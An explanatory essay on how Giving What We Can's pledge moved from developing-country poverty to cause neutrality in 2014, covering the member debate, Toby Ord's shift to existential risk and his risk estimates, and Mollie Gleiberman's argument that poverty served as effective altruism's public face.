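# How Giving What We Can moved from global poverty to cause neutrality and existential risk

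## A pledge to fight poverty in developing countries, 2009 to mid-2014

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is a charity that began in Oxford in 2009. It asks people to promise at least 10% of their income, until they retire, to the organisations that can use the money most effectively. It now calls this promise the 10% Pledge and the people who make it pledgers; in the early years it called them members. At first the promise covered only poverty in developing countries. GWWC opened it to any cause at the end of 2014, and now recommends charities that work on global health, animal welfare and reducing global catastrophic risks (risks of worldwide disaster, including from artificial intelligence). Toby Ord, one of the founders, made a similar move in his own work, from the ethics of aid to the survival of humanity.

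Effective altruism is a movement, which grew partly out of GWWC, that tries to find and take the actions that help others most. A cause area is a broad problem that donations can address, such as global health or animal welfare. Cause neutrality means choosing whom to help based on how much one can help them, without prior attachment to a cause. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

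### The founding

In 2009 Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, decided to commit a large part of his income to effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's own history, he then found that many friends and colleagues were interested in doing something similar. He launched the society that November with his wife Bernadette Young, a physician in training, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. By its own count, the society had 23 founding members. It lists the philosopher Peter Singer and the development economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster among its prominent early members.

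Volunteers ran Giving What We Can until it took on full-time staff in the summer of 2012. It had 64 members after its first year and 391 at the end of 2013. The sums it announced were large for so few members because they included what members would give over their whole careers. The University of Oxford's *Giving What We Can*, a case study that the university wrote to show the public value of its philosophy research, reported that 326 members had pledged over $130 million, or about $400,000 each. Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* put the money already given by members who had joined before that year at $2,438,289, and estimated that they would not otherwise have given about half of it.

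The pledge is a public promise with no legal force. Each member decides alone which organisation best fits its terms, so the wording matters more than it would if a central fund collected the money.

### Why give, and where

The duty to give came largely from Singer, whose book *The Life You Can Save* (2009) asks why people in affluent countries should donate to fight global poverty, and how much. Singer argues that suffering and death from hunger and preventable disease are bad, and that it is wrong not to prevent something bad if you can do so without giving up anything nearly as important. Donations to aid organisations can prevent such suffering and death at a modest cost to the donor, so he concludes that an affluent person who gives nothing is doing wrong. He illustrates this with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone passing by ought to wade in, even if it ruins their shoes, and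 Singer holds that it makes no moral difference if the child is far away.

The problem with this argument is that it applies again after each donation, until a further gift would mean sacrificing something of comparable importance. Ord responded by shifting attention from single acts to long-term commitments. According to the University of Oxford case study, he reasoned that second-guessing the effects of every purchase is largely futile. It is also hard to say which of a non-donor's acts was wrong, whereas the lack of any commitment is easy to identify. A public standard of 10%, which has a precedent in the religious tithe, lets donors spend the rest without guilt, and more people are likely to follow it than a stricter rule. Ord held himself to a stricter standard, promising to give away whatever he earned above £20,000 a year.

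The second part of the case concerned where to give. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), Ord compared two ways to spend $40,000 on blindness. Training one guide dog and its recipient in the United States costs about that much. Surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, costs less than $20 for each patient cured in Africa. The same budget could help one person cope with blindness or cure more than 2,000 people of it. If people have equal moral value, the second use is more than 2,000 times better. The underlying estimate was $7.14 per operation with a 77% cure rate, or about $9.30 per cure, so Ord's $20 figure understated the advantage of surgery.

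To compare interventions for different diseases, Ord used the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which counts years of life lost to a condition plus years lived with it, the latter weighted by severity. He took estimates for 108 health interventions from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 reference work. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. Moving money from the worst intervention to the best would multiply the benefit by 15,000, and moving it from the median to the best would multiply it by 60.

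Ord allowed for error in these estimates. If the best interventions were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as cost-effective as the worst. But one of the estimates had already turned out to be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. The charity evaluator GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the book's figure for treating intestinal worms and found five errors, which it described in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011). Correcting them raised the cost of averting one DALY from $3.41 to $326.43. In Ord's units, the treatment fell from about 293 DALYs per $1,000, near the very top of the range, to about 3, below the median. GiveWell thought the corrected cost was too high and preferred $30 to $80 per DALY, but it also concluded that nobody with the right expertise had independently checked the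 original estimate, and it listed GWWC among the organisations that had cited it.

The case for comparing charities still holds. Even if the top estimate were a hundred times too high, the corrected figure would still be 150 times the bottom one. The 15,000-fold ratio itself deserves little weight, because the highest and lowest figures in a long list of rough estimates are likely to contain the largest errors.

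Another objection was that consequences are not all that matters morally. Ord replied that every plausible ethical theory gives them some weight, and that in global health other moral considerations usually matter much less than the differences in effect. Treating a million people in a relatively affluent city may be less fair than spreading the same treatment between the city and the poorer countryside, but he argued that this unfairness does not remove 99% of the value. He added that choosing the more effective health programme violates nobody's rights.

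This reasoning isn't specific to poverty. It supports giving in poor countries because a given sum buys more health there, and a donor who found a still better use for the money elsewhere would have the same reason to move it. Ord was writing about health budgets, but he did urge funders to consider a wider range of interventions. MacAskill had already gone further in public. In the discussion under his *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* (2012), he answered the worry that people whose lives donors save will go on to eat factory-farmed meat. He replied that most of the good in saving a life comes from slightly faster technological progress, which he valued, very roughly, at a thousand times the benefit to the person saved. He then remarked in passing that for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, poverty relief is "dwarfed by existential risk mitigation".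 The remark was conditional and did not describe GWWC's policy, but it shows that one of GWWC's founders could see an argument for putting another cause ahead of poverty. MacAskill also reported that 34% of surveyed members of 80,000 Hours, GWWC's sister organisation for career advice, intended to give to work on existential risk.

### From fighting poverty to helping people

The earliest version of the pledge in the Internet Archive dates from 26 July 2011, about twenty months after the launch. In that version, members recognise that part of their income can do a significant amount of good in the developing world, and promise to give at least ten percent of what they earn to whichever organisations can most effectively use it "to fight poverty in developing countries". The blogger Jeff Kaufman, whose wife had been GWWC's president, collected the archived versions in *GWWC Pledge History*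 (2023).

Sometime between 8 February and 3 June 2014, GWWC changed the last phrase, so that members promised their money to whichever organisations could do the most with it "to help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come". The opening sentence about the developing world did not change. In smaller edits, GWWC made the promise run "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire" and replaced "without regret" with "sincerely".

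Kaufman notes that the new phrase allowed members to support work that saves lives without making anyone less poor, and work whose benefits take a long time to appear. Including the first kind probably brought the pledge into line with existing practice, since Ord's leading example was eye surgery and GWWC's supporters measured its success in lives saved. Under a strict reading of the 2011 pledge, curing blindness might not have counted as fighting poverty. The revision also allowed members to fund the reduction of existential risk, if they thought it worth funding solely for its benefits to people in developing countries.

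The change left very little trace for its size. Kaufman could find no discussion of it from the time and asked readers to point him to any, but nobody did so in the comments under the copy of *GWWC Pledge History* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. GWWC announced no new pledge in the titles of its blog posts from late March to 12 June 2014. A post on 7 April welcomed readers to a new website, and the rewording may have come with it, though that is a guess from the dates. Members may also have discussed the change in private, as GWWC consulted them about the later revision partly through a Facebook group and mailing lists. GWWC's stated aim did not change. In its plan of 15 May, Giving What We Can (2014) was still working towards "a world without extreme poverty".

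The new phrase in the early-2014 wording required donors to rank organisations by how much they helped people in developing countries, ignoring benefits to everyone else. A donation to lower the risk of human extinction could still satisfy the pledge. Suppose a donor believes that one such project does more good than any other option, producing 1,000 units of benefit for a given donation, while the best poverty charity produces 100 units for the same money, all in developing countries. Extinction would kill people everywhere, and most of humanity lives in developing countries. If we take four fifths as a round figure for their share of the project's benefit, 800 units count. That is eight times the charity's total, so the donation satisfies the pledge.

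More generally, let *s* be the share of humanity in developing countries. A project that benefits everyone equally passes the test if it does more than 1/*s* times as much good as the best poverty charity. If *s* is four fifths, the threshold is 1.25, so the restriction changes the answer only for a donor who thinks the extinction project does more good than the best poverty charity, but less than 25% more. Estimates in this field are far too rough for a difference that small to matter much.

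The donor may believe that a charity campaigning against factory farming produces 1,000 units of benefit, as the extinction project does. None of those units count, however effective the charity is estimated to be, because the beneficiaries are hens and pigs. A charity that trains guide dogs in the United States does not qualify either, because the people it helps are not in a developing country.

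The calculation is less secure if most of the benefit lies in the far future, as many people worried about extinction believe. Countries that are poor today may be rich in two centuries, and the term "developing country" may mean nothing by then. A donor who counts only the next few decades can apply the four-fifths share with some confidence, but has to leave out most of the benefit that made the project look so good. Counting all later generations keeps that benefit, but the donor then has to explain in what sense those people live in developing countries. The donor could perhaps defend such a gift under the literal wording of the pledge, but an outsider who had heard the same words would have expected the money to go to something like malaria treatment.

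The phrase "now and in the years to come", which remains in the present pledge, can be read in two ways. In the discussion under Kaufman's post, one reader took it to include people who do not yet exist, while another had understood it as a promise to keep looking for the most effective organisations each year. Giving What We Can had already adopted the first reading in its October 2014 proposal, *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, where it wrote that the existing text already explicitly covered people who will live in the future.

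Some members were acting on that reading. Giving What We Can reported in the same document that it already had members who thought averting future catastrophes was the best way to help humanity, including the developing world. It said, for example, that someone who considered bioterrorism the biggest risk facing the poor could fulfil the pledge by funding work against it. In reply to a critic, GWWC also mentioned members' donations to Cool Earth, a charity that protects rainforest, and to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group on existential risk with which Ord had worked since 2006. GWWC did not say how many members gave this way, and it did not itself evaluate charities working against bioterrorism. Supporters of animal charities had no comparable way to take the pledge, and the October proposal would make a difference mainly to them.

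## The 2014 debate over opening the pledge to any cause

By autumn 2014, members could already count donations to prevent human extinction towards the pledge, but not donations to help animals. In *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2014) proposed on GWWC's behalf to remove the pledge's restriction to developing countries. She posted the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 October, along with a longer document that members had already seen, and wrote that GWWC's staff and trustees were all inclined to go ahead.

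### The proposal

GWWC wanted to change only two phrases in the pledge. It would delete "in the developing world" from the opening sentence, so that members recognised that some of their income could do a lot of good, without saying where. In the promise itself, the money would go to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others", rather than to those best able to help people in developing countries. GWWC understood "others" to include animals.

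The new pledge also kept the word "most", which Hutchinson thought mattered. Most donors think their charity is effective, she wrote, but a member has to believe the much stronger claim that it is the most effective. She therefore did not expect people in rich countries to keep the pledge by giving to local charities, since money usually does far more for people in extreme poverty. The old text had steered donors abroad by naming the developing world, whereas the new one let them judge where to give. GWWC considered adding a clause about the evidence that some organisations are orders of magnitude more effective than others, but left it out of the final text. Hutchinson expected GWWC to make this point through its website, its recommended charities and conversations with new members.

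GWWC promised to change little apart from the pledge. It would keep its mission, vision, values and branding, hold events about extreme poverty, and evaluate only global poverty charities, among which it counted some climate charities. Hutchinson called this focus on poverty GWWC's comparative advantage. The website would explain the new wording and would probably add a page called something like "Beyond poverty", which would direct people worried about animals to Animal Charity Evaluators.

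### The case for a single pledge

Singer and MacAskill each had a book on effective altruism due in the coming year. GWWC thought the books might bring the idea to a much larger audience, and worried that the term would become watered down until it no longer changed what people did. To guard against this, GWWC proposed giving 10% to the most effective charities as a standard minimum action. It also disliked how separate organisations for separate causes seemed to ask donors to commit to one cause and exclude the rest.

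GWWC was also thinking of people who change their views. Someone might join because fighting poverty looked like the best way to help, and later conclude that preventing factory farming was better. Under the old wording they would have to leave, even if they still gave 10% to the most effective charity they could find. One commenter went further and argued that donors who are open-minded about causes should not promise early in life to support one cause permanently, even if it looks best today. A rough calculation supports this. If a 25-year-old has a 2% chance each year of coming to prefer another cause, the chance of this happening within forty years is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. GWWC let members resign if they could no longer keep the old pledge, but that meant leaving the community.

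GWWC considered having another organisation host the cause-neutral pledge, and discussed this in connection with Effective Altruism Outreach, a project to promote the movement. It decided against the idea because it already had donation dashboards, a member database, newsletters and a community that had taken years to build. Hutchinson also feared that having several pledges would fracture the movement. A critic answered that GWWC's reputation as an anti-poverty organisation was no advantage for a broader pledge, and that it could share its software. GWWC was happy to share the code, but thought personal contact and the sense of joining an existing group mattered more. The critic replied that the existing group had taken a different pledge.

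Tom Ash and others had already built a looser alternative to the pledge, the EA Donation Registry, a website where people could publish plans to give any amount to any cause. Hutchinson thought it served a different purpose, because it did not bring people together around one fixed promise.

GWWC also rejected running two pledges itself, because the texts were so similar that people would confuse them, and hiding the broader one on the website would defeat the purpose of a public declaration. It had previously offered a "Give More Tomorrow" pledge for people who wanted to commit to donating once they got a pay rise or their first job. Psychological research suggested that promises about the future work well, but this pledge did not catch on, and Hutchinson wrote that it seemed only to cause confusion. This is weak evidence against having two pledges for different causes, since Give More Tomorrow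 differed from the main pledge in when people would start to give. GWWC was also offering Try Giving, a trial commitment to an amount of the donor's choice, so it did not object to every alternative to the main pledge.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a better argument for a single pledge. If GWWC kept its restriction, he wrote, he would encourage the animal and existential-risk movements to set up their own pledges. Everyone would then probably wish there were just one, because a donor who changed causes would have to withdraw one promise and make another. He thought GWWC could provide the pledge as a service to the whole movement while continuing to work on poverty.

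### Objections and replies

The comment with the most votes came from an opponent whom others in the thread called Gregory. He argued that practically all morally serious people approve of giving large amounts to those in desperate poverty, while animal welfare and existential risk get much less support from common sense. He therefore saw GWWC as a useful link between effective altruism and everyone else, because it introduced ordinary donors to some of the movement's ideas and attracted people who did not accept all of them. He thought those people helped keep the movement from becoming an "insular, epistemically overconfident and morally arrogant monoculture".

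He feared that GWWC would gradually weaken its poverty mission to accommodate people who considered poverty a distraction, or keep the mission for show under insiders who no longer believed in it. He thought the proposal already conflicted with GWWC's website, which never mentioned animal suffering, and with its slogan, which invited visitors to join the fight against global poverty. He would have preferred a separate cause-neutral pledge, or no central pledge at all.

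Hutchinson agreed that focusing on poverty gave GWWC credibility, but doubted that GWWC would lose that credibility by saying that other causes might also be very effective. She wrote that members who gave elsewhere still thought it hugely important to treat malaria and neglected tropical diseases, and she expected the same of people who joined under the new wording. This is a good answer to the charge that GWWC's commitment to poverty was half-hearted in 2014, but a much weaker answer to a prediction about what GWWC would become after years of recruiting people with other priorities.

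Some commenters suspected that poverty was already becoming a facade for other causes. One claimed that much of the management of the Centre for Effective Altruism, GWWC's parent organisation, thought existential risk, animals or other speculative causes more important than poverty. Another wrote that many people who favoured such causes saw poverty as a good introduction to the movement and expected newcomers to switch later. Someone disputed the claim about the management in a reply, and nobody produced any figures. MacAskill's remark in 2012 that existential risk could dwarf poverty relief gave the suspicion some basis, but the claims about other staff were hearsay.

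A member posting as AlasdairGives argued that GWWC's research might drift, because if many members gave to causes that GWWC did not study, it would be hard to justify studying only one. Hutchinson did not expect such pressure, because she thought almost everyone interested in effective altruism agreed that the world underrated the importance of helping developing countries. She added that GWWC had long had members who gave to prevent future catastrophes, and that this had not led it to evaluate charities working on them.

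This precedent is weaker than it looks because there seem to have been few such members. When a commenter pointed out that GWWC's home page listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies risks from advanced AI, someone replying on GWWC's behalf said that MIRI ranked 42nd out of 43 charities by the amount members had given. GWWC had 644 members at the time. Such a small minority was unlikely to influence the research, but GWWC was now trying to attract more people who favoured other causes.

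AlasdairGives also feared for the reputation of poverty charities. He argued that causes with more philosophical or practical "baggage" would benefit from the credibility of malaria charities while doing nothing to fight extreme poverty. A supporter replied that the causes were not competing, because everyone ultimately wanted to save lives, wherever and whenever people lived. Another commenter responded that they do compete for time and money, which is correct, since money given to one cause can't also go to another. The change could still help poor people if it brought in new donors who gave partly to poverty, or if a larger community made the pledge more persuasive, but neither side had evidence about this.

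He also worried about standards, writing that under the new wording donors would need only a philosophical argument that their cause did the most good, and that many people sincerely believe this about funding evangelical churches. A supporter replied that the old pledge could not easily exclude people with bizarre beliefs about helping the poor either. Both versions relied on the donor's judgement, but the old one specified who had to benefit. It would have ruled out paying for a new church in Texas, whereas the new wording allows this if the donor sincerely believes that nothing else helps others more.

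The critic with the second-highest vote count doubted that the change would raise much money, because many of those who said they would sign the new pledge implied that they would go on giving as before, and people who had never given much might find a broader pledge less attractive. Another reader answered that promises affect future behaviour, so someone who already gives to reduce existential risk may be more likely to continue after pledging. Hutchinson accepted that the direct benefit of having such people pledge was probably small. She cared more about making the pledge a common standard, and said GWWC would probably test whether the new wording put newcomers off.

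The same critic feared that people would take a vaguer pledge less seriously, and reported that one member had said on Facebook that he did not abide by the pledge or feel constrained by its "literal text". But the old wording may have encouraged that attitude, because some members had to stretch it. Alexander admitted that he had used its ambiguity to fund work on existential risk. Giving What We Can's *Our Mistakes* did later say that some young people had signed without seriously considering the long-term commitment, but it attributed this to the way GWWC had promoted the pledge, which included encouraging student groups to run pledge drives between 2014 and 2017.

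The proposal had plenty of support among people who had not joined. One said the restriction to poverty was their main reason for not signing. Another gave to poverty charities and expected to continue, but changed their mind about many things and would have loved to sign the new version. Donors concerned about animals and ecosystems made similar comments, and a couple starting a local group had decided against making it a GWWC chapter because GWWC was not cause-neutral. However, at least one prospective member had been drawn to GWWC because its community focused on global poverty.

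Much of the argument was about supporters of work on existential risk, although GWWC said the change mattered more to supporters of animal charities. Hutchinson reminded commenters that gifts to prevent future catastrophes could already qualify. One commenter, who had refused to sign the pledge unless it changed, then said they would consider signing it as it was. The same commenter also began to lean against the change, partly out of respect for members who had joined on the original terms.

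Hutchinson was right about eligibility, but the new wording made it clear to people concerned about extinction that they could join, and they no longer had to present a gift to the Future of Humanity Institute as aid to developing countries. One commenter concerned with the long-term future did not want to defend that reading, because many people would see it as deliberate misrepresentation.

### Adoption

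Some members also objected to how GWWC was making the decision. One recalled that many pledgers in the members' Facebook group had been unhappy about the idea and was disappointed that GWWC seemed determined to push it through. Hutchinson replied that GWWC was still gathering information. She reported that responses from the Facebook group and the mailing list were "around evenly split", which was better than she had expected, since opponents had more reason to write in. Another commenter thought opponents might instead be underrepresented, because disagreeing in public felt awkward. Hutchinson did not give the number of responses, and those who replied were not a random sample, so the best conclusion is that a substantial number of members opposed the change.

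GWWC adopted the proposed wording unchanged. Archived copies in *GWWC Pledge History* show that the pledge changed between 27 November 2014 and 7 January 2015. Giving What We Can's *Highlights from 2014* (2015) dates the change to November, after several months of consultation, while GWWC's director of community dated it to early December. The change therefore probably happened within a few days of 1 December, about six weeks after the Forum post.

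Giving What We Can explained in its review of 2014 that the new text was for people joining from then on. In October GWWC had said that existing members could choose whether to switch, but it did not report how many did in either of its two reviews covering the change. Giving members the choice meant that GWWC did not rewrite anyone's promise without consent, though this was less helpful to those who had joined because they wanted a community devoted to fighting poverty.

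Membership rose quickly after the change. Giving What We Can reported that 223 people joined in December and January, nearly twice as many as in the whole of 2013, and credited 83 of them to a pledge event organised by students linked to its Cambridge chapter. According to the director of community, about 14 of the 223 (6%) said on joining that they intended to give to causes other than poverty, including seven of the 83 from the event. The director concluded that the event had done more than the new wording to cause the surge. The students organised the event in light of the new wording, so the two effects are hard to separate completely, but few of the new members seem to have joined to support another cause.

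A year later, GWWC wrote that the feeling in its community seemed unchanged and that the benefits of the new wording were hard to gauge. It had ended its review of 2014 by looking forward to more progress towards eradicating extreme poverty.

The new pledge was neutral between causes, but it still committed members to giving money. A later essay, *Contra the Giving What We Can pledge*, argues that GWWC changed its goal without adapting the rest of its plan. Two commenters had raised a related problem in 2014, when they declined to sign because giving away 10% might not always be their best way to do good. A pledge to donate suits global health, where the recommended charities can use the money to treat more people. It may suit other causes less well if they need skilled workers more than funds.

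GWWC has since made only minor changes to the text, adding blanks for the end date and the amount in September 2020, and for the start date in February 2022.

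## Toby Ord's move from global poverty to existential risk

In his early work Ord studied how best to help the world's worst-off people, and advised the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the British government on the ethics of global health. By 2020 he was working mainly on existential risk and advising the UK Prime Minister's Office, the World Economic Forum and the AI company DeepMind about it. Ord (2020) writes in *The Precipice*, his book on the subject, that he came to the topic "only reluctantly". He was slow to turn to the future because there was so much suffering in the present, and the future seemed abstract by comparison. While developing the ideas in the book, he came to think that the risks to humanity's future were just as real and urgent, and even more neglected. He also thought that future people might be even less able than today's poor to protect themselves from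 what others do.

But Ord had known about these risks for a long time. He says in the book's acknowledgements that he thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003, and that they have talked about it ever since (quoted in Gleiberman, 2023, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*). The two were writing together by 2004, though about human enhancement rather than extinction. Ord later joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and was a researcher there in 2007 when he first launched GWWC informally on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians.

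For several years Ord worked on both global poverty and existential risk. His essay on cost-effectiveness in global health came out in 2013. In 2014 he and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had helped found GWWC's first American chapter, wrote about existential risk from new technologies for the annual report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser. Ord probably started his book around 2016, since he said in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018) that he had been working on it for a couple of years. The institute closed in April 2024. By 2025 he was at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, writing about how AI companies' growing use of computing power to run their models, not just train them, affects regulation.

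Ord kept donating while his research changed. In an endnote to the book, he says he keeps at most £18,000 a year for himself, while the University of Oxford's account puts the limit at £20,000. The limit rises with inflation and excludes spending on his child. He had given away more than a quarter of everything he had earned.

### The argument for putting the future first

Ord explained his reasoning to Wiblin (2017) in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He starts from how much of human history may still lie ahead. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old and our species about 200,000. If humanity lasted only another 200,000 years, that would be twenty times the length of civilisation so far (the transcript has 200 times, which seems to be a slip). The Earth should remain habitable for at least another 500 million years, and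 people might also settle other planets. The great majority of people who will ever live could therefore be in the future, and extinction would prevent all of those lives.

People have only recently become able to cause such a loss. For most of history the threats were natural, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, and humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries suggests that the risk from them is small. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about one in 500 million. Nuclear weapons brought a much larger risk. Ord describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while an American warship was dropping depth charges as warning shots. The political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the flotilla that would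 have been enough, but this one happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, who refused. Ord thinks that biotechnology and AI may be even more dangerous, and that humanity's power is growing much faster than its wisdom.

He also thinks very few people are working on the problem. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, highlighted the book's example of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. When a problem is neglected, some of the most useful work on it is probably still undone, so an extra donation may achieve more. This resembles Ord's earlier reason for funding eye surgery in Africa over guide dogs in America. But he could estimate the cost of curing a patient at under $20, and nobody has a comparable estimate for lowering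 the risk of extinction.

The argument also depends on the danger being temporary. Ord calls the present period "the Precipice" and thinks it can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it. At his estimate of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 16%. If every future century were equally dangerous, removing all the risk from this one would add only one century to humanity's future on average. Preventing a catastrophe now is worth vastly more than that only if humanity can reach what Ord calls existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low. He expects this to take decades of work on norms, treaties and institutions, most of which do not yet exist.

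Ord thinks the strongest reason to protect the future is the welfare of the people who could live in it, but he offers other reasons for those who reject that one. The political theorist Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between generations, each of which improves what it inherits and passes it on. A generation that destroyed humanity would break that partnership, and Ord says it would be the worst that ever lived. He also applies the idea of virtue to civilisation as a whole. Risking a billion years for one century is like a person risking their entire life for a few minutes of it, which would be extremely imprudent. Finally, humans may be the only beings who can understand the universe, so their loss could matter on a cosmic scale.

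These reasons support different conclusions. The welfare argument gets stronger as the expected future gets longer, while the duty to pass on an inheritance would apply even if humanity had only a few centuries left. Ord is right that destroying humanity would be terrible under several ethical traditions, but it doesn't follow that preventing it should come before helping people in poverty under all of them, since the present generation also has duties to those people.

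Ord told Wiblin that it would be absurd for a leader like Angela Merkel to dismiss a 50% chance of human extinction on the grounds that nobody would be left to harm. A catastrophe is worse if it kills millions than if it kills thousands, and killing the last billion people can't make it better. This answers the claim that extinction doesn't matter at all, but not the more careful view that billions of deaths would be terrible while failing to create further people is no additional loss.

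Even that critic might have reason to fund the work. Suppose a project lowered the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives on average, without counting anyone unborn. In his endnotes, Ord credits £6 million of GWWC members' donations for malaria nets with saving more than 2,000 lives, or about £3,000 each. The project would save lives as cheaply as the nets if it cost £2.4 billion. But it is hard to know whether any project lowers the risk by that much.

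### The estimates

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he repeated the figures from his book *The Precipice* for four of the largest risks and described how each risk had changed since he wrote it.

| Risk | Chance over 100 years, from *The Precipice* | Direction by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
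| Unaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with humanity's) | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

These four risks add up to about 13.5%, and most of the rest of the 1 in 6 comes from other technologies, including some that nobody has foreseen. AI makes up more than half of the total. If we remove it and treat the risks as independent, the total falls to about 7%. Natural pandemics contribute only 1 in 10,000, because natural diseases do not evolve to kill everyone, whereas someone might engineer one to do so.

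Ord told Wiblin and colleagues how he estimated the existential risk from AI. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. Someone who agreed with the first number but put the second at 2% would get 1%.

Ord calls the figures best guesses and says he usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. They express his degree of belief after studying the risks, and he did not derive them from how often such catastrophes happen. Humanity's long survival sets an upper limit on the natural risks, but there is no such record for machines more intelligent than people. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, the host reminded Ord that the book calls the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative". GiveWell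 could find the hundredfold error in the deworming estimate by checking a spreadsheet, but nobody can check Ord's 1 in 10 for AI that way.

Ord gave no new numbers in 2024, because the old ones were so rounded and none of the risks had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen because the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions scenario, and because scientists had narrowed the range of warming likely to follow a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C, from 1.5–4.5°C. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States, which have the most warheads, was also due to expire in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it. He found the record speed of the Covid vaccines encouraging, but was disappointed by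 how little Britain and the United States had spent on preparing for the next pandemic.

On AI, Ord was encouraged that governments had started to act but worried that the largest technology companies were now racing each other. He also found the shift to language models partly reassuring, because they learn a great deal about human values from what people write, they are not inherently goal-seeking agents, and their abilities might level off near those of the best humans. The last two points are much less reassuring at the end of 2026. Developers have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks, and the models have solved mathematical problems that the best humans had failed to solve for decades.

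### Was poverty a public face?

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argued in a 2023 paper that existential risk, especially from AI, was central to effective altruism from the beginning. She rejects the common story that effective altruists started with poverty and later reasoned their way to existential risk. In her view, leaders presented poverty to the public because it won trust and attracted recruits, and then led some recruits step by step towards the causes the leaders cared about most.

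She spent four years observing the movement's public online spaces without taking part. From a database of more than 12,000 texts she analysed 4,836, including 1,197 from three forums. She also traced old versions of websites and followed the movement's funding. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than with each other. Her method works well for showing what insiders said among themselves, but not how common their views were. She prioritised posts by leaders and core members, and debates about outreach and communication, so people who thought about messaging are probably overrepresented.

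Some of Gleiberman's best evidence comes from GWWC's early years. In 2011, Beckstead presented himself in the media as a campaigner against poverty while writing a doctoral thesis about the far future. In 2012, MacAskill wrote that new effective altruists usually start out concerned about poverty or animals, and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Gleiberman reads this as approval, which fits with his remark that year that existential risk could dwarf poverty relief. She contrasts it with his statement in 2022 that the thought of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold". Both can be true, but only if he had warmed to the idea within about three years of GWWC's launch.

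Her most direct evidence of a strategy is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia. Someone posting as Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a GWWC leader, described the society as "explicitly poverty-focused" but said that its hardcore members were heavily interested in existential risk, as were perhaps 10–15% of members overall. The poster thought that the group that soon became 80,000 Hours should talk in public about saving lives and let its hardcore members hear about existential risk. This is clearly advice to say different things to different audiences, but it is one person's view about the careers group, and the poster treated GWWC's focus on poverty as genuine.

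Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2013 that the other parts of effective altruism mattered only because they would eventually bring more people into "the actual plot". Scott Alexander, who had argued for a single pledge in 2014, wrote the next year that even people who supported AI risk charities, as he did, should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Neither of them ran GWWC, which had already been recruiting for several years when they wrote. Their comments show that some influential people found the focus on poverty useful, but they don't explain why GWWC's founders chose it.

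Gleiberman treats the pledge as an early stage in what the Centre for Effective Altruism called its funnel, in which newcomers give to poverty charities and a few go on to careers in AI safety or in building the movement. She also argues that leaders later renewed their emphasis on giving partly to protect the movement's reputation, after it had begun to spend large sums on its own members. Some people felt misled. One former employee of an effective altruist organisation was disturbed to hear colleagues say that poverty was just a way to "get people in the door". Another member, who had joined because of the recommended poverty charities and took several years to accept longtermism, "never felt duped". Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* draws on Gleiberman's research to accuse the movement's leaders of planning a deception, but Gleiberman herself has no doubt that everyone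 working in effective altruism sincerely believes they are doing good.

People's priorities could also diverge without anyone planning it. Anyone trying to do the most good with limited money has to decide whether they can reliably influence the distant future. People who describe their aim in the same words may therefore choose AI safety if they think they can, or malaria nets if they think they can't. Ord's case for comparing health charities did not depend on the beneficiaries being poor, so he could keep the same principle when he changed causes.

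Ord's account is consistent with most of Gleiberman's evidence. He doesn't claim to have discovered existential risk late, and someone can know about a problem for years before putting it first. He also published research on global health and gave up a large part of his income, which suggests he believed in the cause. But the introduction to *The Precipice* doesn't mention that he was already working at an institute devoted to humanity's future when he founded GWWC.

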